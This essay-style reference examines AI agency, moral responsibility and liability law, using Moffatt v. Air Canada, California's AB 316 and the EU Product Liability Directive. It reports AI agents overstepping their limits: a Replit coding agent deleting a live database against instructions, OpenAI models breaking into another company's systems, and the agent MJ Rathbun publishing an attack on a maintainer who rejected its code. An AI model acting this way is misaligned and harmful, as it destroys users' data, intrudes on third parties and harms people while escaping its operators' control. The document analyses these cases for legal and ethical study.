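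The people in and around a company can be responsible too. List says they may be responsible for carrying out the company's decisions, authorising them, or designing the organisation. Operators, owners and developers have similar roles around an AI system. But people are parts of a company, while they usually only cause an AI system to exist and run. List compares a developer to a parent, who shapes a child but isn't normally responsible for what the child does as an adult. That comparison understates developers' responsibility. A provider that still runs a model can come close to inspecting its every action and rewriting its character overnight, and parents can't do either with a grown child.

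The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* imagines a future Boeing with AI agents as engineers, managers and quality inspectors, and doubts that we can assume such a group would be responsible in the way a human group is. If AI agents replaced Ana, Ben and Carla, the ferry company would keep its ships and its place on the register but lose the people who could be ashamed of the sinking.

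### What blame requires

*Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, gives the best-known account of the control that blame requires. On this account, the process that actually led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis, must meet two conditions. It must be *receptive* to reasons, meaning that it leads the agent to recognise them in an understandable pattern, including some moral ones. It must also be *reactive*, meaning that in at least one possible situation it would lead the agent to act on a good reason to do otherwise.

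They set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them, because people often understand what they should do but don't do it. Suppose a ferry manager refuses the captains' request for a warning light because it costs too much, but would have bought one if the insurer had insisted. The manager can weigh reasons and act on them, so being unwilling to listen to the captains is no excuse.

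We could test a coding agent for this with repeated runs, as for the code freeze, this time varying its reasons not to delete the database. If it stopped when a deletion would ruin the customer but carried on when it would lose one spare file, that would suggest it recognises reasons in a sensible pattern. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, is less optimistic, because it is unclear which process inside an AI system produced an action and how sensitive to reasons that process needs to be. Looking for beliefs inside the system doesn't yet solve this, because probes meant to detect whether a model believes a statement can fail when someone adds a "not" to it.

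Fleig-Goldstein suggests testing instead whether a system changes its strategy when its own limits change, so as to keep following a norm as well as it can. For example, a programmer who knows she is tired may check a command twice before running it. A system with this kind of commitment to a norm is a candidate for blame if it breaks the norm, while a system without the commitment is just incompetent. An advantage of this test is that we can observe whether a system adjusts in this way. But someone still has to decide which limits excuse a failure, and that looks a lot like deciding when to blame.

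Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the agent's own. The agent must have come to see itself as the source of its actions and as a fair target for others' reactions to them. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks most AI systems fail this sort of requirement, because a system whose designers supplied its moral responses isn't autonomous, and that artificial moral agents are more likely to come from evolution. But founders design companies too, so the same objection might apply to them. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, describe four responsible organised groups that are a problem for existing theories of this kind, which make responsibility depend on an agent's history. One could reply that a company inherits its autonomy from its members, but then it isn't responsible quite independently of them.

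Even if a system meets these conditions, "responsible" can still mean different things. The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three:

- Attributability: the action expresses something about the agent's character or commitments.
- Answerability: the agent can give its reasons and respond to criticism.
- Accountability: others may hold the agent to a demand, for example by resenting what it did or imposing a penalty.

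The sloppy ferry company was responsible in all three senses. Its safety failures were typical of it, its managers could explain them, and a court could have fined it. An AI agent comes closest to meeting the first sense, attributability, because models differ consistently in how often they break rules. It is less answerable, because the reasons it gives on request may not be the ones that caused its actions. Accountability seems furthest off, because retraining a model is closer to repairing it than to punishing it, unless the model would care about being retrained.

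### Is there a responsibility gap?

If an AI agent isn't responsible for a harm, perhaps nobody is. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that manufacturers and operators of learning machines can't in principle predict what those machines will do, and so can't be responsible for it. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007, which runs roughly like this:

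1. Someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war.
2. If an autonomous weapon deliberately kills soldiers who are surrendering, its programmers aren't responsible, provided that they warned the army that it might do such things.
3. The officer who ordered its use didn't control its choice of target, so it would be unfair to blame the officer.
4. The weapon isn't responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
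5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The step about the officer is the weakest. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground can't say which child it will bite, but is still to blame when it bites one. List agrees that unpredictability alone probably doesn't excuse manufacturers and operators, but thinks there could still be gaps in responsibility, because everyone might take proper care and the system might still do something we would blame a person for.

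That last clause matters because an ordinary accident doesn't leave a gap. We don't look for a culprit when a car's brakes fail without warning. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that critics have asked whether the usual examples are just accidents, and offers chatbots as a more convincing case. When a chatbot makes what sounds like a promise, somebody seems to have made it.

Giessler (2026), in *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, summarises a 2025 paper by Luciano Floridi that raises a different worry. Floridi places AI between persons and tools, as an agent without a mind. When such an agent causes harm, the user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the system but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system but didn't build it to do this. All three are responsible, but each so slightly that the responsibility has no effect.

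This argument treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that each person's share shrinks as more people are involved. But if three people push a parked car off a cliff, each can be fully to blame. The argument may well still describe how people feel, and a company whose staff all feel slightly responsible may fix nothing. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) argues that AI produces an *abundance* of responsibility, with many parties responsible for the same harm. If so, the difficulty is choosing whom to pursue and making them respond. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) similarly reduces the gap to two older problems: harms to which many people contribute, and the agency of groups.

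Someone may also have to answer for a harm without being to blame for it. In an old philosophical example, a lorry driver kills a child without being at fault. We wouldn't blame the driver, but we would think badly of one who drove on and said it was nobody's business. Kiener (2025) develops this into a theory of "strict moral answerability". The theory could oblige an AI provider to explain what its model did and try to put things right, even if the provider had taken every reasonable precaution. This would fill much of the responsibility gap without blaming anyone unfairly.

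### The circle

Definitions that make responsibility part of agency fail the test of independence. We can't use them to find out who is responsible for a harm, because applying them requires knowing that already. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, observes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming they have robust moral responsibility, so the problem mostly affects philosophers' definitions. Under a definition that includes responsibility, an investigator who already blamed Replit's coding agent would call it an agent, one who blamed Replit would call it a tool, and each could then cite the label as support for the blame.

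One way to avoid the circularity is to require only the *capacity* for responsibility. A healthy driver who has a seizure that nobody could have foreseen and hits a cyclist has that capacity but isn't responsible for the crash. We can therefore establish the capacity without deciding who was to blame for a particular harm.

The repair works only for moral agency. A fox raiding a henhouse is an agent but lacks the capacity for responsibility, so that capacity can't be necessary for agency in general. For Gudmunsen, an agent only has to interact systematically with its environment and have some capacity for representation and motivation, while a *moral* agent must also respond adequately to moral reasons and generally be capable of responsibility.

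We also need a way to detect the capacity. Testing whether it would be fair to blame the system for things in general would make the definition circular again. Gudmunsen instead uses the standard conditions, that an agent controls its actions and is aware of their relevant consequences. An investigator can look for awareness and control without any opinion about blame. But then the definition could name those two abilities and drop the word "responsibility" without losing anything. For this reference, that means replacing the fourth condition with the abilities that responsibility requires, at least when the question is who was to blame.

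A deeper objection is that there may be no prior fact about responsibility to discover. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2024) traces disputes about the responsibility gap to a question of "metaphysical priority". It locates the problem in how we think about responsibility, not in the technology. In my own words, the question is whether we blame people because they are responsible, or whether they are responsible because our practice is to blame them. On the practice-first view, associated with P. F. Strawson, even the capacity for responsibility depends partly on how we treat one another.

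Companies give the practice-first view some support. List and Pettit suggest that holding a group responsible can lead it to develop the procedures that make it fit for responsibility, much as parents help children become responsible by treating them as slightly more responsible than they are. This could work for an AI agent only if blame had a lasting effect on it, through its notes or further training.

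### Making an AI agent a legal person

Legal responsibility depends on whom lawmakers choose to count as a legal person. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. These robots would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its position and said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

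Laukyte argues in *Artificial agents among us* that artificial agents should have rights similar to those of group agents if they meet the same conditions. List is more cautious. A university can own buildings and sign contracts because this is useful to people, not because the university matters for its own sake, and an AI system could have rights on the same basis. List suspects that granting them isn't worthwhile as long as AI systems have only limited autonomy. Personhood for an AI system also wouldn't excuse the people behind it, just as incorporation doesn't excuse a dishonest director.

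The practical danger is that a firm could assign its riskiest work to an AI person with only $10 in the bank, so anyone the AI harmed could collect no more than $10 after winning in court. List would therefore require assets or insurance. In high-stakes settings, List would also ban autonomous systems unless they are fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that demanding "moral" AI is too onerous, since there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

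Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and Utah followed in 2024. These laws leave open whether an AI system can act, but they prevent it from becoming a defendant with its own money, so anyone it harms has to sue a person or a company.

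## An airline's chatbot and a California statute: how law assigns liability

Jake Moffatt sued Air Canada over wrong advice from the airline's chatbot and won 812.02 Canadian dollars. The claim was small, but lawyers still cite it when they discuss who is responsible for what an AI system does, because the airline seemed to argue that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a chatbot's incorrect answer about bereavement fares. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver on the airline's website, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the same reply linked to a web page explaining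 that the airline didn't accept claims after the trip. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, applied for a partial refund within a week, and was still arguing about it in February. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, inferred that the chatbot would have to be "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". So the airline may never have explicitly claimed that its chatbot was a legal person. Its argument would also have excused it from liability for anything a human employee told a customer, although companies are generally liable for that.

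Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, and that the chatbot's answer was the airline's own statement because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

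He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The decision contains two slips in addition, and by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

Rivers never learned what kind of program the chatbot was, because Air Canada gave no information about it. The result would have been the same for a language model or a menu of prepared answers. He also didn't ask whether the chatbot had actual or apparent authority, as he might have with an employee. The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of his reasoning. Rivers had no evidence about how anyone had built or tested the chatbot, and he inferred a lack of care mainly from the wrong answer and the airline's poor excuses. A small-claims tribunal can rely on that inference in a $650 dispute, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

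*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court reached a similar result in June 2026. The court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". It also rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case from 2024, the word "agent" did matter, but it referred to a company rather than to software. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the court allowed a claim that a firm selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent.

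Liability is fairly easy to assign in these cases because the companies published the words or sold the service. It is harder to assign when a system acts on somebody else's website. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a dispute in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that browsed the site through customers' accounts. The developer argued that the agent had its user's permission to use the site. A federal court rejected this argument at a preliminary stage and ordered the developer to stop, but the order is on hold during an appeal. If the court is right, a user's permission doesn't entitle an agent to use a website when the owner objects.

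### The defence that California removed

California has put the main idea of *Moffatt* into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers lawsuits against defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the bill "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

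The bill is also narrow. Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and they can still argue that someone else was partly at fault. Senators clarified these exceptions in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The bill doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so a plaintiff still needs another ground for suing, such as the state's long-standing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by managing their property without ordinary care.

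Suppose a coding agent deletes a Californian customer's live database, and the customer sues the company that runs the agent. The company can't defend itself by saying that the agent did it on its own. It can still argue any of these:

- The disk had already failed, so the customer would have lost the data anyway.
- Nobody could reasonably have expected the agent to do such a thing.
- The customer ignored a warning and gave the agent the password to the live system.

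The court doesn't have to decide whether the agent acted autonomously, because the defence fails even if it did. The statute's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, doesn't contain the word "agent". It covers any machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can "infer" from its input how to produce outputs that influence its surroundings. Two judges could disagree about whether a simple device infers anything, but this would make little difference to liability, because a court would be unlikely to let a defendant blame the device even if it fell outside the definition.

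The defence of unforeseeability is a more serious problem. A company that can't plead "the AI acted by itself" can still plead "we couldn't have known that the AI would do this", with much the same evidence. How much California's statute changes the law therefore depends on how strictly the state's courts interpret foreseeability.

### Defective products in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive avoids much of this argument, because an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must prove a defect, damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider foreseeable use and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, the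 product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release.

Proving a defect inside a neural network could be very expensive. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

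Under the directive, individuals can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. A tenant whose learning thermostat let the pipes burst might recover the cost of a ruined carpet, while Moffatt would get nothing. Jason Lemkin couldn't have used the directive either, because the Replit agent deleted business data. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though governments can choose to remove this defence. It isn't enough that the company itself didn't foresee the harm.

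| | *Moffatt* | AB 316 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to pay | The company whose website gave the advice | Whoever is liable under other law | The manufacturer, or sometimes an importer or seller |
| What the claimant must prove | A careless, misleading statement, reliance on it, and loss | Whatever the underlying claim requires | A defect, damage, and a link between them |
| Does it matter if the system is an agent? | No | No, but it must count as AI | No |
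| Main weakness for claimants | They have to show carelessness | Defendants can still plead unforeseeability | It excludes purely financial loss |

### What officials mean by "agentic AI"

Liability law can do without a definition of an AI agent, but regulators who want to impose special duties on such systems need one. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) examined eleven attempts to define agentic AI, most of them by public bodies, and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition. The attempts were mostly guidance, and much of it described AI in terms normally used for human minds. New South Wales describes AI agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". A European Commission report mentions an ability "to make judgment calls and weigh tradeoffs". New Zealand's guidance attributes "agency" to these systems.

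Osmond and Jego object that a language model doesn't weigh anything, because it only predicts tokens. But an accurate description of the mechanism doesn't rule out a broader description, as Anscombe's example of the man at the pump showed. Their own proposed definition refers to a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", so they rely on such words too.

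Their practical advice is better. They want regulators to look at what developers decide, such as which tools a system can use, which data it can reach and whether a person has to confirm each step. An inspector can check these things without a theory of mind. But they go too far when they describe an agent's behaviour as "strictly bounded by the system prompt". A prompt is an instruction, which an agent can disobey, as Replit's agent did with an instruction Lemkin had repeated many times.

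The European Commission's report and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, use "agentic AI" only for systems in which several AI agents work together. Under that definition, a single AI agent with access to a bank account wouldn't be agentic, but three chatbots that exchange messages might be. If any duties depended on the label, a company could avoid them by using a single agent.

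Osmond and Jego's complaint about "levels of autonomy" is weaker. They argue that autonomy isn't a matter of degree because a system either runs in a loop with tools or it doesn't. The loop makes a big difference, but systems that have one still differ in how long they run and how much they can do without approval. The shopkeeper Claudius, for example, could set prices but not pay for stock. Osmond and Jego themselves call some systems "highly agentic" and refer to "Level 3" agents.

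They also call it a myth that AI agents learn and remember, because the model's weights stay fixed. But this confuses a model with the system built around it, which is the same mistake they criticise the G7 countries for making. A system like the OpenClaw agents can change a good deal while the weights stay the same, so a regulator might well want to inspect it again.

The survey was also out of date on Singapore when it appeared in March 2026. Its assessment is based on a general framework from 2020, although Singapore had published one specifically for agentic AI that January.

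The US E-SIGN Act of 2000, which Baker McKenzie quotes, contains a binding definition of a related term, "electronic agent". It means a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action", or to respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing each step. The definition is fairly precise, and it covers a script that reorders printer ink as well as an AI agent that books flights. A court can apply it without deciding who is to blame, but the definition doesn't settle who has to pay. A contract made by an electronic agent is enforceable only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the court has to look elsewhere for the rules on attribution.

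The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, uses its definition for a different purpose. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill covers consumer programs that plan, act and use tools to complete a task instead of just responding to one prompt. These programs would need a user's authorisation, which the user could limit and revoke, and would have to keep records of their actions. A rough definition is good enough for rules like these, because wrongly including a simple program only leads to some unnecessary record-keeping.

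### An act that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into another company's systems. A few weeks later, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who was liable.

American lawyers began with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under it when the "actor" is an autonomous AI agent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the act requires intent, and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack anyone. It suggests negligence may fit better, because OpenAI deliberately ran powerful models without some of their safeguards in an environment that turned out not to contain them. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the conduct would ordinarily be illegal if a person had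 done it, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence.

Even in criminal law, where somebody usually has to have had a guilty mind, calling the models agents wouldn't help a prosecutor, who can't put a model on trial. The offence that Britain created after the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster depends on how a company organises its work, not on whether companies have minds. An offence of reckless release would work in much the same way.

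California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI over the intrusion on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It refers to "autonomous AI agents" throughout, but calls the intrusion OpenAI's attack. It also calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, the company tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant.

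OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This reply may not help OpenAI, because if every lab had identified the problem before July, it would be difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. No court has ruled on the case yet.

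*Law at the Speed of AI* takes a strict view of foreseeability, based on older cases, in which a defendant has to be able to foresee the *kind* of harm but not exactly how it comes about. In one of these cases, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a lamp fell in while two boys were playing there. The paraffin caused an explosion that nobody would have predicted, and one of the boys was badly burned. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children. On this approach, a company that runs a coding agent today can foresee that it might destroy data, because other agents already have, even if nobody can predict which command it will use. An entirely new kind of harm would still go uncompensated unless the law imposed strict liability. Ryan Calo, a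 law professor quoted by Axios, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

### Is existing law enough?

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's AI agents resemble ordinary products more than people think, and that the law needs adjusting rather than replacing. Much of his case rests on incentives. American courts often judge carelessness by the Learned Hand test, under which it is negligent to leave out a precaution if

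B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that separating test data from live data costs a company $5,000 a year and removes a 2 per cent chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000, so the company is negligent if it doesn't separate them. If the chance is only 0.2 per cent, the expected loss is $2,000, and the company isn't. With a new AI system, however, the two sides may have very different estimates of P, and only the developer may have the data.

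Causation is also hard to prove, because even a carefully built system makes mistakes. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases in which a doctor's error reduces a patient's chance of recovery. If an AI agent causes a $100,000 loss, and better testing would have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing it, the developer would pay $40,000. He would also treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, like a faulty sensor, so that developers would be liable for it even if they had been careful. Users would be liable when they understood the risks and took them anyway, as when a doctor treats a patient relying only on a chatbot's advice.

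Others think developers escape liability too easily. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Christina Lee, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, calls developers "shadow principals". A developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. The developer then has some of a principal's influence over the agent, but courts have no clear basis for imposing on it the duties that would protect users and third parties.

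The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Herbosch also thinks existing law gives developers too little incentive to make AI safe. But the critics have a good point about people who don't use the AI. Herbosch's division of responsibility relies partly on warnings, which work for a doctor who has read about an AI tool's error rate. The company whose systems OpenAI's models entered in July wasn't using those models, so no warning to users could have protected it. It also couldn't spread the cost through the price of a product or refuse to take the risk. In cases like that, the argument for making the developer pay without proof of carelessness is strong.

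Ramakrishnan (2026) doubts that lawsuits after harm occurs can be enough for the most advanced models. We depend on developers to discover the dangers, and a developer that looks hard for them may produce evidence that it foresaw the harm. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House has so far preferred lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that American law covers rogue AI agents.

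### Three companies and one mistake

All these rules are harder to apply when AI agents from several companies work together. Suppose a traveller asks company X's AI agent to arrange a trip. X's agent passes the hotel booking to company Y's agent, which has company Z's agent make the payment. X's agent writes the date as 03/04, meaning 3 April. Y's agent reads it as 4 March and books a room that the traveller can't cancel. Each agent followed its own format correctly, no person chose this combination of agents, and the traveller may never have heard of Y or Z.

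Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains why several legal doctrines fit this situation badly. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but X's agent chose them while it was working. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees requires somebody to have authorised the work, and nobody at X authorised Y's agent specifically. Courts can also divide damages among wrongdoers, but a fair division requires knowing what each one contributed, and agents from different companies often leave no usable record of what passed between them.

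Srinivasan adds that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. On a plain reading, they all do, since each developed or used AI that allegedly caused the harm. But each company can still blame the other two, so the traveller could defeat that defence against all three and still be unable to prove whose fault the mistake was.

Srinivasan therefore proposes that companies log every handover between agents and give each agent an identity traceable to its developer. Lawmakers would also decide how to divide liability among the companies. One option is to presume that the company behind the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise. This seems the most useful for the traveller, who at least knows about X. X can also choose which companies' agents its own may use, and it can require those companies to agree to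 repay it for their agents' mistakes.

### When there is nobody to sue

A claimant also has to find the defendant. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether an identifiable person or organisation can answer for them. They borrow these categories from medieval English animal law.

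| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: a free model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: a network of AI agents that earn money and create more agents |

Medieval villagers held owners responsible for dangerous dogs, put up with foxes and killed wolves. We can use these categories without deciding whether the animal, or the program, is an agent in any deeper sense. Farrar gives the July intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario, but that seems wrong. OpenAI lost control of its models, but everyone knew whose they were, and California knew whom to sue. The case seems more like that of a dangerous dog that escapes but still has an owner.

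AB 316 is of little use against an AI agent that, like a fox or a wolf, has no owner to sue, because it only removes a defence from a defendant who is already in court. The EU directive goes further, since a claimant who can't reach a foreign manufacturer may be able to sue the importer or, in some cases, the online marketplace. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which many people use to run AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a public register that would tie each AI agent to a legal person, and organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems. This could work for banks and government departments, but it would do less for blogs and free software projects, where anyone with an email address can take part.

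Plaintiffs in California can sue people whose names they don't know. Bonta's complaint names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "DOES 1-100", which are placeholders for defendants whom the state may identify later. The state would have to identify those defendants before it could collect money from them.

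## An agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer: the definitions applied to one event

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The person who ran the agent later made a statement but stayed anonymous, so if Shambaugh went to court, he too might have to name a placeholder as the defendant. The attack was public, but much of what led to it is uncertain, which makes it a good case for seeing how far each definition of agency depends on the facts.

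Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that he had found a small way to speed up the library and had written out the solution so that a beginner could make the change as practice, which took him longer than making it himself. An agent called MJ Rathbun, which, like Ash, ran on OpenClaw, submitted the change instead. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, so Shambaugh closed the request.

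Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log on the agent's blog, covers what happened next. By its own measurements, the agent had made one operation 36 per cent faster. It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code, and found at least seven speed improvements of his that the project had accepted, including one of 25 per cent. It then wrote about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, published them on its blog, and posted a comment with a link under the closed request. The link was broken, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. The comment, which Willison (2026) reproduces, includes the line "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons in its log.

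The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. The maintainers would not have merged its code anyway, because they decided the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines.

### What is documented and what rests on the operator's word

Shambaugh used GitHub's public activity data to work out that the agent's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into this period. The pattern of activity is strong evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out that somebody sent the software instructions.

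We depend on the operator for what the agent had been told. In the statement Shambaugh quotes, the operator calls the project "a kind of social experiment" and says they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders, and blog often so they could read about its work instead of getting messages. They say they hadn't read the article before it went up, and write, "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile," though an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same.

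The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file said "Don't be an asshole", banned leaking private information, and called everything else "fair game".

It isn't clear who wrote these lines. The file contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it and an instruction to tell the user about any change. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like AI writing. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added, and mentions that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The agent's blog has a nearly identical copy of the file, without the last few lines, but this is weak corroboration because the operator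 could post there too.

As for supervision, the operator says their replies to the agent were five to ten words long. When it told them about a comment on GitHub, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its article, they wrote "you should act more professional". We have only the operator's word for these messages, but anyone could see that the agent was still running six days after the attack.

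Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Some of his evidence is stylistic, such as the agent's posts using straight apostrophes while the operator's statement uses curly ones, as if it came from a word processor. That suggests the two had different authors, but it doesn't show who decided on the attack. Better evidence would have been on the agent's machine, which the operator has deleted, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026).

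### Five verdicts on the same event

The table is based on the assumption that the agent researched, wrote and published the article without anyone telling it to or checking the text first, which Shambaugh considers the most likely explanation.

| Definition | Was the system an agent? | The fact this turns on | Who answers for the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal definition (Kenton and colleagues) | Possibly, but nobody has run the test | Whether it would have behaved differently if attacks had different effects | The definition doesn't say |
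| Bent's minimum requirements | Yes | It pursued a goal in several steps, kept notes and changed something outside itself | The requirements don't say |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | No | It didn't sustain itself, and its standards came from others | Not the system, but they don't say which person |
| Keshet | Not the kind that can be responsible | Its words meant nothing to it, on Keshet's account | Designers, deployers, users and institutions |
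| List and Pettit | Yes, but probably not one that is fit to be held responsible | Whether it could judge that the attack was wrong and act on that judgment | The people around it, and the system too if it was fit |

The causal definition is the hardest to apply here. Suppose projects always banned agents that attacked their maintainers, but often reconsidered after a polite appeal. An agent that learned this and became polite would pass the test. MJ Rathbun apologised after the criticism and made no further attacks, but the operator says they had also told it to be more professional, so we can't tell whether the criticism or the instruction changed its behaviour. Correcting the broken link isn't good evidence either, because a program with a fixed rule for broken links could do that. Someone could give the published personality file to new agents and run them on simulated projects that react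 in different ways, but this would be only a rough version of the test, because the operator kept switching between models from several providers.

Bent's requirements are easier to apply. The word "meaningfully" still leaves some doubt, but less than in the case of a single email, because the article changed what strangers thought of Shambaugh. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog.

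Under Barandiaran and Almendros's definition, the agent's ability to edit the file that shaped its character counts slightly in favour of calling it an agent. But its existence depended on a machine that the operator supplied and later deleted. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a looser working definition, in which an agent is a distinct part of a larger system that perceives, acts and pursues goals of any kind. MJ Rathbun would easily qualify. According to the paper, stronger definitions may require the goals to be in the agent's own interest. Although it made no difference to Shambaugh, much of the disagreement about this agent is therefore over whether its goals were its own.

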